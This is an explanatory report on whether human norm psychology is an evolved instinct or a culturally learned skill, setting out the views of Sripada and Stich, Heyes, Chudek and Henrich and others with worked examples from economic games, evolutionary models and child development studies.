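# Whether Human Norm Psychology Is an Evolved Instinct or a Culturally Learned Skill

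## What norm psychology is and what the dispute is about

Norm psychology is the set of mental processes by which people learn the norms of their group, follow them, react when others break them, and talk about what people ought to do. Every known human society has norms, and children take part in them before they start school. Researchers disagree about where these mental processes come from. Some think humans evolved processes specialised for norms through natural selection. Others think children start with general-purpose abilities and learn the specialised processes from the people around them, roughly as they learn to read.

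A four-year-old at an ice-cream van can show what a theory of norm psychology has to explain. Last summer she went straight to the window, and her father had to pull her back. This summer she goes to the end of the line by herself, and when an older boy cuts in ahead of her, she tells him he has to wait. The theory has to explain how she learned the rule, why she is willing to follow it when pushing in would get her the ice cream sooner, why she minds when someone else breaks it, and how she can put it into words. She might well mind even if the boy had cut in front of a stranger and hadn't delayed her.

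In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) distinguishes three kinds of observable normative behaviour. Compliance is acting as the group approves, enforcement is responding favourably or unfavourably to how others act, and commentary is saying what people ought and ought not to do. People often show one without another. Many adults can recite a rule that they break every day, and many who would never jump a queue keep quiet when someone else does. So a single answer, "inborn" or "learned", may not fit all three.

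### Norms, motives and learning

The field takes its name from *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter by the philosophers Sripada and Stich (2012) that first appeared in 2006. They treat a norm as a rule that makes some actions required, permissible or forbidden, whether or not any law or institution backs it. Queuing at an ice-cream van fits this description well, since no law requires it. So do unspoken rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk, which are among the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). This report uses "norm" to mean a standard of behaviour in a group that marks what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and that people uphold through their reactions to one another.

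Heyes objects to defining the field by rules because the definition assumes something about the mental processes that researchers are trying to discover. An observer can describe the girl's behaviour with the sentence "people must wait their turn", but that sentence need not exist anywhere in her head. She might go to the end of the line out of habit, or because she was once scolded for pushing in. *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (Heyes, 2022), a reply to commentators, adds a comparison with group size. Members' beliefs about the size of their group may affect whether they stay or leave, but nobody would think those beliefs are enough to explain how large the group is. Similarly, explaining a group's rule against spitting involves the group's history, surroundings and institutions as well as what is in its members' heads.

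A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, while a prescriptive norm is what they hold one another obliged to do. If most customers at an ice cream van order vanilla, that is a descriptive norm, and a child who asks for pistachio has done nothing wrong. Waiting in line is both common and obligatory, as most prescriptive norms are, so a child who sees only orderly queues can't tell whether queuing is a duty or just the local custom. The child can learn which it is from other people's reactions when someone cuts in line, if there are any reactions to see.

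A motive for following a rule is instrumental if the girl waits because she wants her father's approval or fears a scene. She would push in if neither were at stake. An intrinsic motive is wanting to do something for its own sake. Sripada and Stich hold that norms generally come with intrinsic motives, and they borrow everyday cases from the economist Robert Frank, such as tipping at a highway restaurant one will never visit again, or handing in a lost wallet full of cash. They claim only that people comply more than selfish reasons would predict. People with an intrinsic motive to comply may still break the norm when another motive is stronger, and people who comply usually have selfish reasons as well.

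Much of the dispute is about whether an intrinsic motive has to be inborn. Heyes thinks it does not. Her example is a child in Victorian society who learns to stand up whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child stands to get smiles and attention. But the bodily feeling of rising is paired with those rewards so many times that it becomes pleasant in itself, and eventually the child stands without thinking of a smile. If this is right, a motive can be intrinsic even though it is entirely learned.

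The process at work in the example is reinforcement learning, which means learning from consequences: actions with good outcomes become more likely, and actions with bad outcomes less so. In the simplest textbook version, the learner keeps a value V for an action and corrects it after each outcome r by a fraction α of the surprise:

new V = V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner got and what she expected. If waiting in line starts with a value of 0, each wait brings a reward of 1, and α is one half, the value climbs to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over the first three waits, and the prediction error shrinks each time. Like food, a hug or a scowl can serve as r. Children also learn by watching what happens to others. For example, a child learns something about giving when she sees another child give away a toy and get a hug.

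Reinforcement learning is domain-general, meaning that the same process serves many kinds of problem, from working a light switch to choosing lunch. A domain-specific process deals with one kind of problem and responds to its own kind of cue. Psychologists often give face recognition as an example. A domain-specific norm process would handle norms differently from how the mind handles other regularities, such as a van coming at four o'clock.

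### The economic games

Much of the evidence about norms comes from experiments in which people play games for real money, or for stickers and sweets if they are children. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2020) describes the standard games. The last column of the table is for players who are anonymous and meet only once.

| Game | What the players do | What a player who cares only about money would do |
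|---|---|---|
| Dictator Game | One player divides a sum with a partner, who has no say | Keep all of it |
| Ultimatum Game | One player proposes a division; if the partner rejects it, both get nothing | Offer the smallest amount possible; as the partner, accept anything above zero |
| Third-party punishment game | An onlooker to a Dictator Game may spend money of their own to take a larger sum, often three times as much, from the dictator | As the onlooker, spend nothing; as the dictator, keep everything |
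| Public goods game | Each member of a group puts any part of a stake into a common pot; the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally | Put in nothing |

In a version of the public goods game by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, which Sripada and Stich describe, four players start with 20 units each, and every unit put in the pot pays 0.4 units to each of the four. A player who contributes c units therefore ends with 20 − c + 0.4 × (total in the pot). If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 and each gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three give everything, that player, called a free-rider, ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. Each unit contributed is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, whatever the others do. In one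 condition, players could also punish each other by paying 1 unit to destroy 3 of someone else's. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round and kept everyone anonymous, so a punisher could not hope to get the money back through better treatment later.

The games are useful because it is clear what a purely selfish player would do. When somebody in a Dictator Game gives away half the money, a wish for money cannot be the reason. But this does not by itself show that the player is following a norm, because kindness or a wish to look decent in front of the experimenter could also explain it.

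### Genes, culture and gadgets

The idea that humans evolved a special psychology for norms comes largely from dual-inheritance theory, which researchers have been developing since the 1970s. The theory holds that people inherit from one another through both genes and learning, and that both kinds of inheritance evolve. As Henrich and Muthukrishna explain, a child gets genes from two parents, with very few copying errors, but may pick up habits and beliefs from dozens of people, selectively and with many errors, so culture usually changes much faster. Genes and culture also shape each other. Once cooking had spread by learning, bodies with smaller stomachs and weaker jaws could do well, and human bodies now depend on cooked food although nobody is born knowing how to cook. Dual-inheritance theorists argue that norms shaped genes in a similar way. For a very long time, people lived in groups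 where those who broke the rules lost hunting partners, mates and allies, and sometimes their lives. People born quick to pick up the local rules and inclined to keep them would have done better in such groups, and genes for those traits would have spread.

Heyes's alternative is based on the idea of a cognitive gadget. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2018) uses the term for mental mechanisms that are found only in humans and that cultural rather than genetic evolution has shaped. Reading is the uncontested example. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too young for natural selection to have built a reading mechanism into the brain. Yet a practised reader has something that looks very much like one, which is specialised, runs without effort and is hard to switch off. In the Stroop test, for example, people asked to name an ink colour stumble when the letters spell out a different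 colour. Anyone who met adult readers and knew nothing of the history of writing might take reading for an instinct. Heyes thinks that conscious, rule-guided thinking about norms is also the product of long and effortful learning from other people that practice has made automatic.

Reading also shows that whether an ability is specialised and whether it is genetically inherited are separate questions. Reading is a specialised skill that people learn, whereas they inherit the basic capacity for reinforcement learning, which is general. Much confusion about norms comes from treating evidence on one question as if it settled the other.

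### Where the two sides agree and where they part

Both sides distinguish the content of norms from the mechanism that processes it. The content is what a given group requires or forbids, and the mechanism is whatever in the mind picks up that content and turns it into behaviour. In reading, the content is the text and the mechanism is the ability to read it.

Both sides accept that people learn the content of most norms, and the ethnographic record strongly supports this. Sripada and Stich contrast the Semai of the Malaysian rain forest, who forbid even insults and slander, with the Yanomamö of South America, who permit violence to settle quarrels and admire displays of bravado. Nearly every society restricts killing, assault and incest in some way, but societies differ on who may not be killed and which cousins one may marry. The fact that every society condemns "murder" is weak evidence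 of agreement, since the word already means wrongful killing. Even the ban on sex within the nuclear family has exceptions, since brothers and sisters married openly in Roman Egypt. Some theorists suspect that a few norms, perhaps those against incest and intentional harm, are innate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the case for an evolved norm mechanism does not depend on this, and its proponents usually leave the question open.

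No one disputes that norms matter greatly for cooperation. Henrich and Muthukrishna imagine five fishers who each catch fish on only one day in twenty. A fisher who eats alone has about a one in five chance of going a month with no fish (0.95 to the power of 30). If all five share, the chance that nobody lands anything for a month is below one in two thousand (0.95 to the power of 150). A sharing norm that people reliably keep can therefore prevent starvation. But norm psychology covers more than cooperation because, as Henrich and Muthukrishna also point out, reputation and punishment will hold up almost any norm once it is in place, useful or not. Their examples include food taboos and the binding of girls' feet.

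The two sides disagree about the mechanism. Sripada and Stich propose that humans are born with one system dedicated to acquiring norms and another dedicated to putting them into practice, and most dual-inheritance theorists who write about norms hold something close to this. Heyes proposes that children start following norms through general-purpose learning, much of which humans share with other animals, and later acquire a specialised way of thinking about norms through conversation and other learning from people who already have it. Both accounts include roles for genes and culture. Dual-inheritance theorists think that human genes adapted to pressures created by culture. Heyes thinks that the ways of thinking themselves varied from group to group, and that the ones that worked well spread by learning. She grants that genetic evolution made some difference, for instance by giving babies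 a bias towards faces and voices and a stronger taste for social rewards, but she argues that these changes help children learn everything from other people, not just norms.

If she is right, adults pass on rules to children and also build their capacity to think in terms of rules. A society that stopped building that capacity could lose some of it, as a society that closed its schools would lose reading. If she is wrong, children would still look for rules in almost any upbringing, and only the rules would change.

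The answer also matters to people who hope to build brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would learn and be motivated by the same broad principles as the human brain. If people follow norms because of inherited mechanisms specific to norms, the builders would have to identify those mechanisms and copy them. If people follow norms mainly because of general learning and a human upbringing, the builders would have to give the AI the right rewards and upbringing.

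Some researchers take neither side. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023), developmental psychologists whose experiments with young children both camps cite, accept many of Heyes's criticisms of the evolved-system view but find her own account too lean. According to Heyes, they think that humans alone inherit a rich capacity for shared activities in general, rather than for norms in particular. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, by contrast, questions whether there is any specialised way of thinking to explain. People may reason about what is forbidden much as they reason about what causes what. In that case neither natural selection nor culture has built a norm mechanism, and Heyes concedes that Sterelny may be right.

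## The case for an evolved norm system

The standard form of the evolved-system view comes from a diagram by Sripada and Stich, with one box for each of the two inborn systems they propose. The first, an acquisition mechanism, turns what a child sees and hears into stored norms, whichever group the child grows up in. The second, an execution mechanism, turns stored norms into behaviour. The acquisition mechanism starts working early in life and runs automatically. People cannot switch it off, although it may wind down some time after adolescence.

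### One norm's path through the system

A girl who has not yet learned to queue runs straight to the window of an ice-cream van. Her father pulls her back and tells her they have to wait, and a woman in the line frowns. The girl's acquisition mechanism has to detect these reactions as cues that some norm is in force, then infer what the norm requires. The inference is hard because the scene fits several rules, such as "children must keep away from the window" or "everyone must stand behind that particular woman". After a few more queues, at the bakery and at the swings, only "whoever came first goes first" fits everything she has seen. The acquisition mechanism then passes this rule to the execution mechanism.

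The execution mechanism stores the rule in what Sripada and Stich call the norm database. When the girl walks up to a different van a year later, the mechanism detects that the rule applies to her there. It makes her want to go to the end of the line, whether or not anyone praises her for it. When the older boy cuts in, it detects a violation and produces anger and an urge to punish. A four-year-old acts on that urge by telling him he has to wait, though she may say nothing if he is big enough.

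The model's boldest claim is that any rule stored in the database, whatever it requires, comes with a wish to comply and a wish to punish violators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to disgust. Once something registers as disgusting, a person wants to avoid it and treats whatever it has touched as contaminated. A tourist who reads about a local custom in a guidebook knows the rule but has not acquired it in this sense, and will probably stop following it after the trip. The link between storage and motivation also helps Sripada and Stich explain why every society has norms although the norms differ so much. People everywhere inherit the same two mechanisms and fill the database with local rules.

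Sripada and Stich leave much open, including which cues the acquisition mechanism responds to. Children learn some norms before they have seen anyone punished for breaking them, so punishment, the obvious candidate, cannot be the only cue. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards studied records of children's everyday misdeeds in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York, and found that the children often heard the rules stated explicitly and repeatedly. Explicit instruction is therefore probably another cue, which is slightly awkward for a theory of an inborn mechanism because any general-purpose learner could use it too.

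The form of an entry in the database is also unclear. It might be something like a sentence or a collection of remembered cases. If it is a collection of cases, the girl would judge a new situation by how much it resembled queue-jumping she had seen before, and a vividly told story could sway her by bringing one memory to mind rather than another.

Sripada and Stich also don't know how selective the acquisition mechanism is. They doubt the "Pac-Man thesis", their name for the idea that children absorb whatever norms surround them, with no preference for some over others. Some theorists propose a universal moral grammar, an inborn limit on which moral rules children can learn, but Sripada and Stich put more weight on mild biases that add up over generations. For instance, the philosopher Shaun Nichols found that among the rules in sixteenth-century etiquette manuals from northern Europe, those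 against disgusting acts were more likely than others to have survived into modern manners. Disgust may make a rule easier to notice and remember.

### How genes could have come to support it

Sripada and Stich set aside the question of how such a system could have evolved. Chudek and Henrich offer an answer in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* (2011). Some time in the last two million years, human ancestors began to accumulate know-how about tools, fire and food that no one could have worked out alone. Natural selection then favoured people who learned well from others and tended to copy the skilled, the prestigious and the majority. This copying made neighbours more alike and created new advantages in doing things the same way, such as gathering at the same place each season or using the same gesture to warn of a viper. Someone who used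 a different gesture was at a disadvantage even if nobody minded. So selection also favoured people who noticed and followed what most of their group did.

Groups then began to enforce their customs by punishing offenders or refusing to help them. Chudek and Henrich argue that this enforcement created selection for the rest of norm psychology: spotting rules quickly, feeling shame or guilt after breaking them, and wanting to keep them for their own sake. An intrinsic motive to follow rules protects people from their own miscalculations, because someone who steals only when it seems safe will sometimes misjudge the risk.

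This step relies on a result that the theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published in 1992, that punishment can keep almost any behaviour going once it is common. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose everyone in a large village has to help dig a well. Digging costs each person c, everyone gets the same benefit B from the well, and the others impose a penalty p on anyone who stays at home. One person's work makes almost no difference to B. So:

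payoff from digging = B − c

payoff from staying at home = B − p

A villager does better by digging whenever the penalty for not digging, p, is larger than the effort of digging, c. If the effort is 1 and the penalty is 3, a villager who digs ends up 2 better off than one who doesn't. The benefit of the well, B, is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. The villagers would keep digging even if the well were dry, and they would keep up a custom that harmed them all, for which B is negative. Chudek and Henrich mention groups that reshape infants' skulls or spread disease by eating their dead.

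If punishment can sustain any norm, a child can't know in advance which norms its group will enforce. Natural selection should therefore favour a readiness to learn and follow whatever the local rules are over an inborn preference for a particular norm, such as sharing food. This is a good argument for the structure of Sripada and Stich's model, in which the mechanism for acquiring norms is inborn but their content is learned.

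To explain why so many norms are useful, Chudek and Henrich appeal to cultural group selection, in which groups with more successful norms win wars, grow faster, attract migrants or are imitated, so that their norms spread. Selection between groups is usually weak when it acts on genes, because migration mixes the groups, but norms can stay distinct despite migration if newcomers adopt the rules of the group they join. As cooperative norms spread, people with more cooperative dispositions would have done better within their groups, and their genes would have spread too.

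Punishment also needs explaining, however, because it burdens the punisher. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, someone who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others gets the benefits of an orderly group without that burden. Boyd and Richerson had found that even when punishers gain more than they lose, punishment spreads only to a modest share of the population. Chudek and Henrich list several possible solutions. People may copy the majority when punishing requires little sacrifice, a group may set up a common fund for punishment that also penalises anyone who fails to contribute, or punishers may be advertising their quality as mates or allies. In all of these, a norm that requires sacrifice is stable once it is common but cannot spread while it is rare, so something else has to get it started, such as chance or an influential leader in a small group. Researchers do not yet know which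 solution real societies used, and Chudek and Henrich call for fieldwork to find out.

### Models in which a taste for norms evolves

The weak point in evolutionary accounts of norm-following is that people who follow norms at their own expense end up with less than people who don't. Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson tested whether people could still evolve to internalise norms, which in their sense means acquiring an intrinsic motive to follow them. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017), they modelled individuals who could join group projects and punish those who did not. A press release from NIMBioS, a research institute for mathematical biology, reports that internalisation evolved readily in the model, both when groups struggled against nature, as in hunting or defence against predators, and when they fought each other.

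Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, rebuilt this model and extended it. Each simulated agent chooses whatever gives it the highest utility, a score for how much it wants an outcome. When only prescriptive norms matter, the score has two parts:

utility = (1 − α) × π + α × (vₓx + vᵧy)

Here π is the agent's material payoff, x is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if it punishes and 0 otherwise. vₓ and vᵧ are the values the group's norm places on cooperating and punishing. The agent inherits α, a weight between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the agent cares only about its payoff, and if α is 1, it cares only about the norm.

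Suppose an agent loses 0.3 by cooperating, cooperating has a normative value of 0.5, and there is no punishment. An agent that does nothing scores 0. If α, the weight on the normative value, is 0.2, cooperating scores 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.14, so the agent doesn't cooperate. If α is 0.5, cooperating scores −0.15 + 0.25 = 0.10, so the agent cooperates. The agent starts cooperating once α exceeds 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375. But if punishers take 0.4 from anyone who doesn't cooperate, even an agent with α at 0 will cooperate, because losing 0.3 is better than losing 0.4.

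Agents choose by utility, but within a group they reproduce according to payoff. The agent with α at 0.5 willingly gives up 0.3, but this still lowers its payoff by 0.3, so selection within groups pushes α down. Selection between groups can push α up, because groups that cooperate more are more likely to survive and multiply in the model. Kido and Takezawa ran the simulation for 30,000 generations with groups of 16. Half of each group moved elsewhere every generation, and α started close to zero.

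In some conditions α rose to between 0.2 and 0.4 and more than 80 percent of agents cooperated. This happened only where the norm valued punishing sufficiently more than cooperating. Where it put the full value of 1 on cooperating and 0.5 on punishing, only about 3 percent cooperated. Kido and Takezawa suggest that free-riders easily exploit agents who internalise a norm of helping. The cooperative societies contained two kinds of agent: "vigilantes" who had strongly internalised the duty to punish, and selfish agents who cooperated to avoid punishment. That fits poorly with a norm system that every normal human shares, since many agents in these societies hardly cared about norms.

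Kido and Takezawa then gave agents a second inherited weight, on doing what most of the group does. When this weight started near zero, it stayed there, so they ran the model again with an average starting value of 0.3. They assumed that conformity had already evolved for other purposes, as feathers evolved for warmth before birds used them to fly, a change of use that biologists call exaptation. Cooperation now rose above 70 percent in the condition where it had been 3 percent. Conformity often held the first cooperative groups together until punishers became common, and then declined. But the result depends on how young agents get their first habits. They normally start with random behaviour, and when they copied their parents instead, conformity kept selfish groups selfish and cooperation could not become established.

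These simulations make it plausible that caring about norms could have been advantageous. They can't show what mechanism makes people care, because the modellers built α into the model. They assume that genes set α directly and that it stays the same throughout life, and they keep the norm itself fixed for all 30,000 generations. The equation is the same whether a person's high α comes from a dedicated norm database or from an ordinary reward system that responds more strongly to approval, combined with the kind of learning that made standing up feel pleasant to Heyes's Victorian child.

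### Four arguments for innateness

The case for a dedicated mechanism must therefore rest mainly on facts about people today. Heyes sorts the evidence from Sripada, Stich and their successors into four kinds: norms are universal, they are important, children grasp them early without being taught, and people follow and enforce them for their own sake. She mainly objects that nobody has explained why these facts should point to an inborn norm mechanism.

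The universality of norms would be strong evidence for an evolved norm system if nothing else could explain it. Sripada and Stich note that isolated groups have norms, and that nothing suggests norms spread from a single society. Heyes replies that societies may have developed them separately, because they faced similar problems of living together and their members had the same general abilities. Cooking is also universal, but it isn't considered an instinct. Separate invention would be hard to believe if every society had the same norms or took its norms equally seriously, but societies differ in both respects.

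The psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues have measured how seriously societies take their norms. Tight cultures, such as those of India and Japan, have many strict norms and little tolerance for people who break them. Loose cultures, such as those of the Netherlands and Ukraine, have fewer, weaker norms and more tolerance. Gelfand's group argues that tightness is a response to past and present dangers, such as natural disasters, disease, invasion and scarcity, which call for close coordination. Heyes does not claim that this refutes the evolved-system view, and it doesn't, because people might inherit a norm system that becomes stricter in dangerous surroundings. But children with strict parents might also simply learn to be strict. Tightness is not evidence for either view until each side says how much variation it expects and of what kind.

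The argument from importance is the weakest of the four taken alone, because reading is important too and is too recent to be an instinct. Sripada and Stich can point out that norms govern food, sex, status and the choice of a mate, and so affect how many children people have. Heyes accepts that natural selection could act on this, but she distinguishes two things it might have produced. One is a "Big Special" mechanism, which is complex, found only in humans and dedicated to one job. The other is a set of "Small Ordinary" changes to abilities that other animals share, such as paying more attention to faces. Chudek and Henrich explain why people who learned and kept the local rules would have done well, but both kinds of change would have made people better at that, so their account doesn't show which one evolved.

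The evidence from childhood is more promising. Sripada and Stich cite studies in which children between three and five distinguished norms from other social rules. Other researchers found that differences between societies in ideas of fairness were largely in place by age nine, and that most of the moral differences between children in Chicago and in Bhubaneswar, India, had appeared by age seven. But children could have learned these things by then, so their age alone proves little. Researchers would need a "poverty of the stimulus" argument, showing that children know more about norms than their surroundings could have taught them. Heyes points out that Sripada and Stich never tried to show this.

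They come close with one argument, which is that adults tell children what the rules are but seldom if ever tell them to be angry with people who break them. Yet a child who learns that hitting babies is wrong gets angry at someone who hits a baby. Heyes answers that adults also convey their attitudes without deliberately teaching them, through their tone of voice, outbursts and casual remarks about other people. A child who has watched a parent fume at a queue-jumper, for example, has had a lesson in anger. This reply is reasonable, but it too needs numbers, to show that children see enough of this behaviour before they start protesting themselves.

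The best evidence for intrinsic motivation comes from Fehr and Gächter's anonymous public goods game. Over six rounds, 84.3 percent of the players paid to punish someone at least once, and 34.3 percent did so five times or more, although they could not expect to gain from it. Sripada and Stich conclude that people want to punish for its own sake. Heyes largely agrees, but suggests several ways people could have acquired this desire. Players may not quite believe that they will never meet the others again. They may have found that punishing benefits them in ordinary life and kept the habit in the laboratory. Or they may have learned to value punishment from other people. Chudek and Henrich add that cooperating and punishing in locally approved ways activate the brain's reward circuits much as receiving money does. This supports the idea that people find these actions rewarding, but it doesn't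 show that the reward is inborn, because people learn to value money too.

Sripada and Stich might reply that the four kinds of evidence are stronger together. They wrote that it was hard to see how the facts they had collected could be explained without inborn mechanisms. That argument depends on there being no other good explanation, and Heyes has now proposed one that covers the same facts. Of the four kinds of evidence, only early development seems likely to show which of the two explanations is right, if someone can measure what children hear and see before they begin to enforce norms.

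### A system assembled from parts

Some defenders of an evolved norm system have moved from a two-part model to a less tidy one. Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* (2018), describe a more or less integrated collection of subsystems. Some are genetic adaptations that develop in nearly any culture, and others are local products of imitation, trial and error or deliberate thought. Kelly and Davis keep Sripada and Stich's claim that people who acquire a norm are intrinsically motivated to comply with it and to punish those who break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls norm psychology, so understood, a kludge, meaning a clumsy assembly of parts that works well enough. On this view, the parts evolved separately to solve problems such as choosing whom to learn from, cooperating and avoiding parasites, and only later came to work together.

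Kelly thinks disgust is fairly old and was not originally social, but came to play several roles in group life, including aversion to the members and values of hated outside groups. Pride, shame and loyalty may be newer emotions that evolved together with life in large groups governed by norms.

The kludge is more plausible than a single purpose-built system, because evolution often puts old parts to new uses. It is also harder to test, because if researchers find that one part, such as the tendency to copy prestigious people, is not specific to norms, a defender can say that this part originally evolved for something else. The kludge is closer to the view of Heyes, who also thinks that people inherit many capacities that norm-following draws on. But Kelly and Davis think humans also inherit much of the organisation that makes those capacities work together as a norm system, whereas Heyes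 thinks each child has to build it with the help of other people.

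## The case for norm-following as a culturally learned skill

Heyes divides norm psychology into two layers. The implicit layer consists of inherited, general-purpose processes of attention, memory and learning that people share with many other animals. These processes are fast, automatic and mostly unconscious. The explicit layer, which she calls a cognitive gadget, is slower, deliberate thought about what other people expect, allow and forbid. Heyes argues that this layer is specialised for norms, and that children build it, largely through conversation, from the more general abilities of reasoning and mindreading (attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others).

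### From a rewarded habit to a rule

Suppose a toddler at a playgroup offers another child a toy car, and the toddler's mother hugs her. The toddler has no idea that anyone ought to share. She learns that this kind of movement, in this kind of place, tends to bring hugs, just as she learned that reaching for a toy tends to bring the toy. Each hug raises the value she places on giving at playgroup. At home she gives the car to her brother, who runs off with it, and she comes to value giving to him less. She will now tend to share at playgroup and not at home, without noticing any inconsistency.

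The implicit layer also affects how she treats other children. People and animals generally like what is familiar and tend to find surprises unpleasant. If the children at playgroup usually share, a boy who hoards the cars makes her uncomfortable, and she is less friendly to him. Heyes counts this as enforcement because it in effect punishes the boy, although the girl isn't trying to teach him anything.

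Over the next few years, adults talk to her about sharing. They tell her that her brother was hoping for a turn, or that she is supposed to share at home too. She begins to understand that people expect her to share, and that their smiles and scoldings depend on what they expected. She may think of the expectation as something in her brother's mind, or as a rule that belongs to a situation, such as "at playgroup we take turns". Heyes thinks people in all societies use both ways of thinking, but that societies differ in how much they rely on each.

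The rule also helps the girl understand her own behaviour and feelings. It explains why she sometimes gives away a toy she would rather keep. Her vague unease when she keeps it becomes guilt, and her irritation with the boy becomes indignation. She can now say "you have to share" and argue about whether that includes birthday presents. Heyes thinks a child without the earlier habits would struggle to reach this stage, because talk about expectations would explain little in her own life.

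The habits still matter in adults, but explicit thought can override them. In trust games, where one player hands over money and hopes the other will return some of it, players who have heard about their partner's moral character learn less from what the partner then does. Explicit thought can also become automatic with practice, so an adult's instant feeling that doing harm is worse than letting it happen could have been learned, even if it is specific to norms and hard to explain. The speed of adults' moral reactions is therefore not evidence that those reactions are inborn.

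### How culture could improve a way of thinking

Heyes argues that cultural selection can spread ways of thinking about rules, as well as the rules themselves. Two villages might have the same rule against taking other people's tools. In one, adults who discuss a theft with their children ask whether the taker meant to return the tool and what the owner had agreed to. In the other, they ask only who took it. Children in the first village learn to think about intentions and agreements whenever someone breaks a rule, including rules their parents never discussed. If this prevents feuds, the village may grow, found new villages or attract imitators, and more children in the next generation will learn to think this way. This can happen without anyone understanding why this way of thinking prevents feuds. Heyes makes an exception for lawyers and moral philosophers, whose methods of reasoning about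 norms were partly designed on purpose, as algebra was.

This account is coherent, but Heyes does not trace a real case of it. To do so, researchers would have to show that groups differ in how they think about norms, that children learn these differences from the people around them, and that some groups did better because of them.

The experiments in *Norms emerge through iterated learning* show how culture can produce a new rule. People passed short advice along a chain of learners. The first people in the chain had no information about whether an action, such as eating certain poisonous berries, was forbidden. But they passed on advice in the form "don't do it", and later learners concluded that the action was forbidden and that people who did it would be punished. A prohibition emerged although no one had set out to make one. However, the learners could already think of actions as forbidden.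 Heyes wants to explain the origin of this ability, which is harder to demonstrate.

### Conversation and schooling

Most of Heyes's evidence that children learn the explicit layer from other people is correlational. For example, English speakers use modal verbs such as "must", "may" and "should" to talk about duty and permission, and Gordon Wells reported in 1979 that children who use more of these verbs tend to have parents who use more of them.

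Walker, Hennig and Krettenauer (2000) assessed the moral development of 10- to 15-year-olds from their comments on a series of dilemmas. The quality of the children's conversations with parents and friends predicted their moral development. Conversations were most helpful when the other person drew out the child's opinion, checked that they had understood it, and talked about moral conflicts the child had experienced. Theo Dawson (2002) studied people aged 5 to 86, using tests developed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg that score the reasons people give for their moral judgments. Scores rose in a straight line with years of formal education. Heyes reports the direction of these results but not their size, so we can't tell from her article how much conversation and schooling might matter.

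Genes could partly explain all three results. Parents who use many modal verbs pass on their genes as well as their way of talking. If genetic differences accounted for half of the variation in how often people use these verbs, and the effects of different genes added up, the correlation between a parent and a child would be about 0.25 even if the child learned nothing from the parent's talk. Thoughtful children may also draw adults into better conversations, and people who reason well may stay in school longer. Studies of adopted children and experiments that taught randomly chosen parents to discuss dilemmas differently could help separate these explanations. Heyes agrees that researchers still have to trace the variation to its sources, and calls for them to record children's opportunities to learn as carefully as their genes.

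She also cites a finding about stories that is harder to explain by genes. Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story, but they can find it when they explain the story to an adult. But an ability that appears within minutes was probably there already and needed only a prompt. There is also suggestive evidence that children in China show indirect reciprocity (favouring people who have been kind to others) at age three, while children in Germany show it at five. However, the countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to know what the Chinese children had learned, or from whom.

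Defenders of an evolved norm system can accept that conversation matters, because Sripada and Stich's acquisition mechanism also needs information from other people. A study would count against their view only if it showed that conversation changes how children reason about norms, not just which norms they know or how well they express themselves.

### Whether thinking about norms is special

According to Heyes, Sterelny objects that norms may be a special subject that people think about in an ordinary way. The most relevant research uses the Wason selection task, a puzzle about four cards. In one version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the cards show A, K, 4 and 7. People must turn over only the cards needed to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, but most people overlook the 7, which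 would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back. People do much better on a version with the same logic in which the cards stand for customers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. They check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people solve the bar version with a pragmatic schema, a set of abstract rules they have learned for one kind of situation. The schema for permission includes the rules that anyone who takes the action must meet the condition, and that anyone who meets the condition may take the action. People who apply these rules see right away that they need to check the sixteen-year-old. According to Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people imagine the possible situations and look for one that conflicts with the rule. They do this whether the rule is about duties, causes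 or letters on cards, so they need no special rules for permission. On this theory, the bar version is easier because people can more easily imagine an underage drinker than a vowel on the back of a 7.

Heyes finds the evidence for schemas persuasive but admits that she is not a specialist, and that few specialists would say either theory has clearly won. Most of the experiments tested Western participants on this one task. She also extends her comparison with reading. People can both recognise normative behaviour and produce it, just as they can both read and write, and they vary greatly in both skills. Moral philosophers aren't unusually good people, just as experts on literacy don't read unusually fast. The comparison makes a gadget plausible, but ordinary reasoning could also become quick and automatic after years of practice on one subject.

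If schemas do turn out to be the better explanation, this will support the view that the reasoning is specialised, but not necessarily that it is learned. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have used the same puzzle to argue that humans evolved special processes for reasoning about social exchange.

### Norms without rules

Heyes wanted to define norm psychology by behaviour, to avoid assuming that people have rules in their heads. The philosophers Westra and Andrews (2023) are sympathetic but doubt that she has succeeded. Compliance and enforcement both seem to imply a rule. Almost any behaviour can also count as compliance, from wearing black to keeping quiet, so it is hard to see what the cases have in common apart from a rule.

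Heyes replies by defining compliance as behaviour that other group members keep going by their reactions, and enforcement as behaviour that keeps compliance going. The two definitions depend on each other, but this is no worse than defining buying and selling together. Under these definitions, other animals can also have norms. If newcomers to a group of vervet monkeys adopted the group's food preferences because the other monkeys rewarded them for it or punished them for eating something else, Heyes would call this normative behaviour, even if no monkey intended to teach them.

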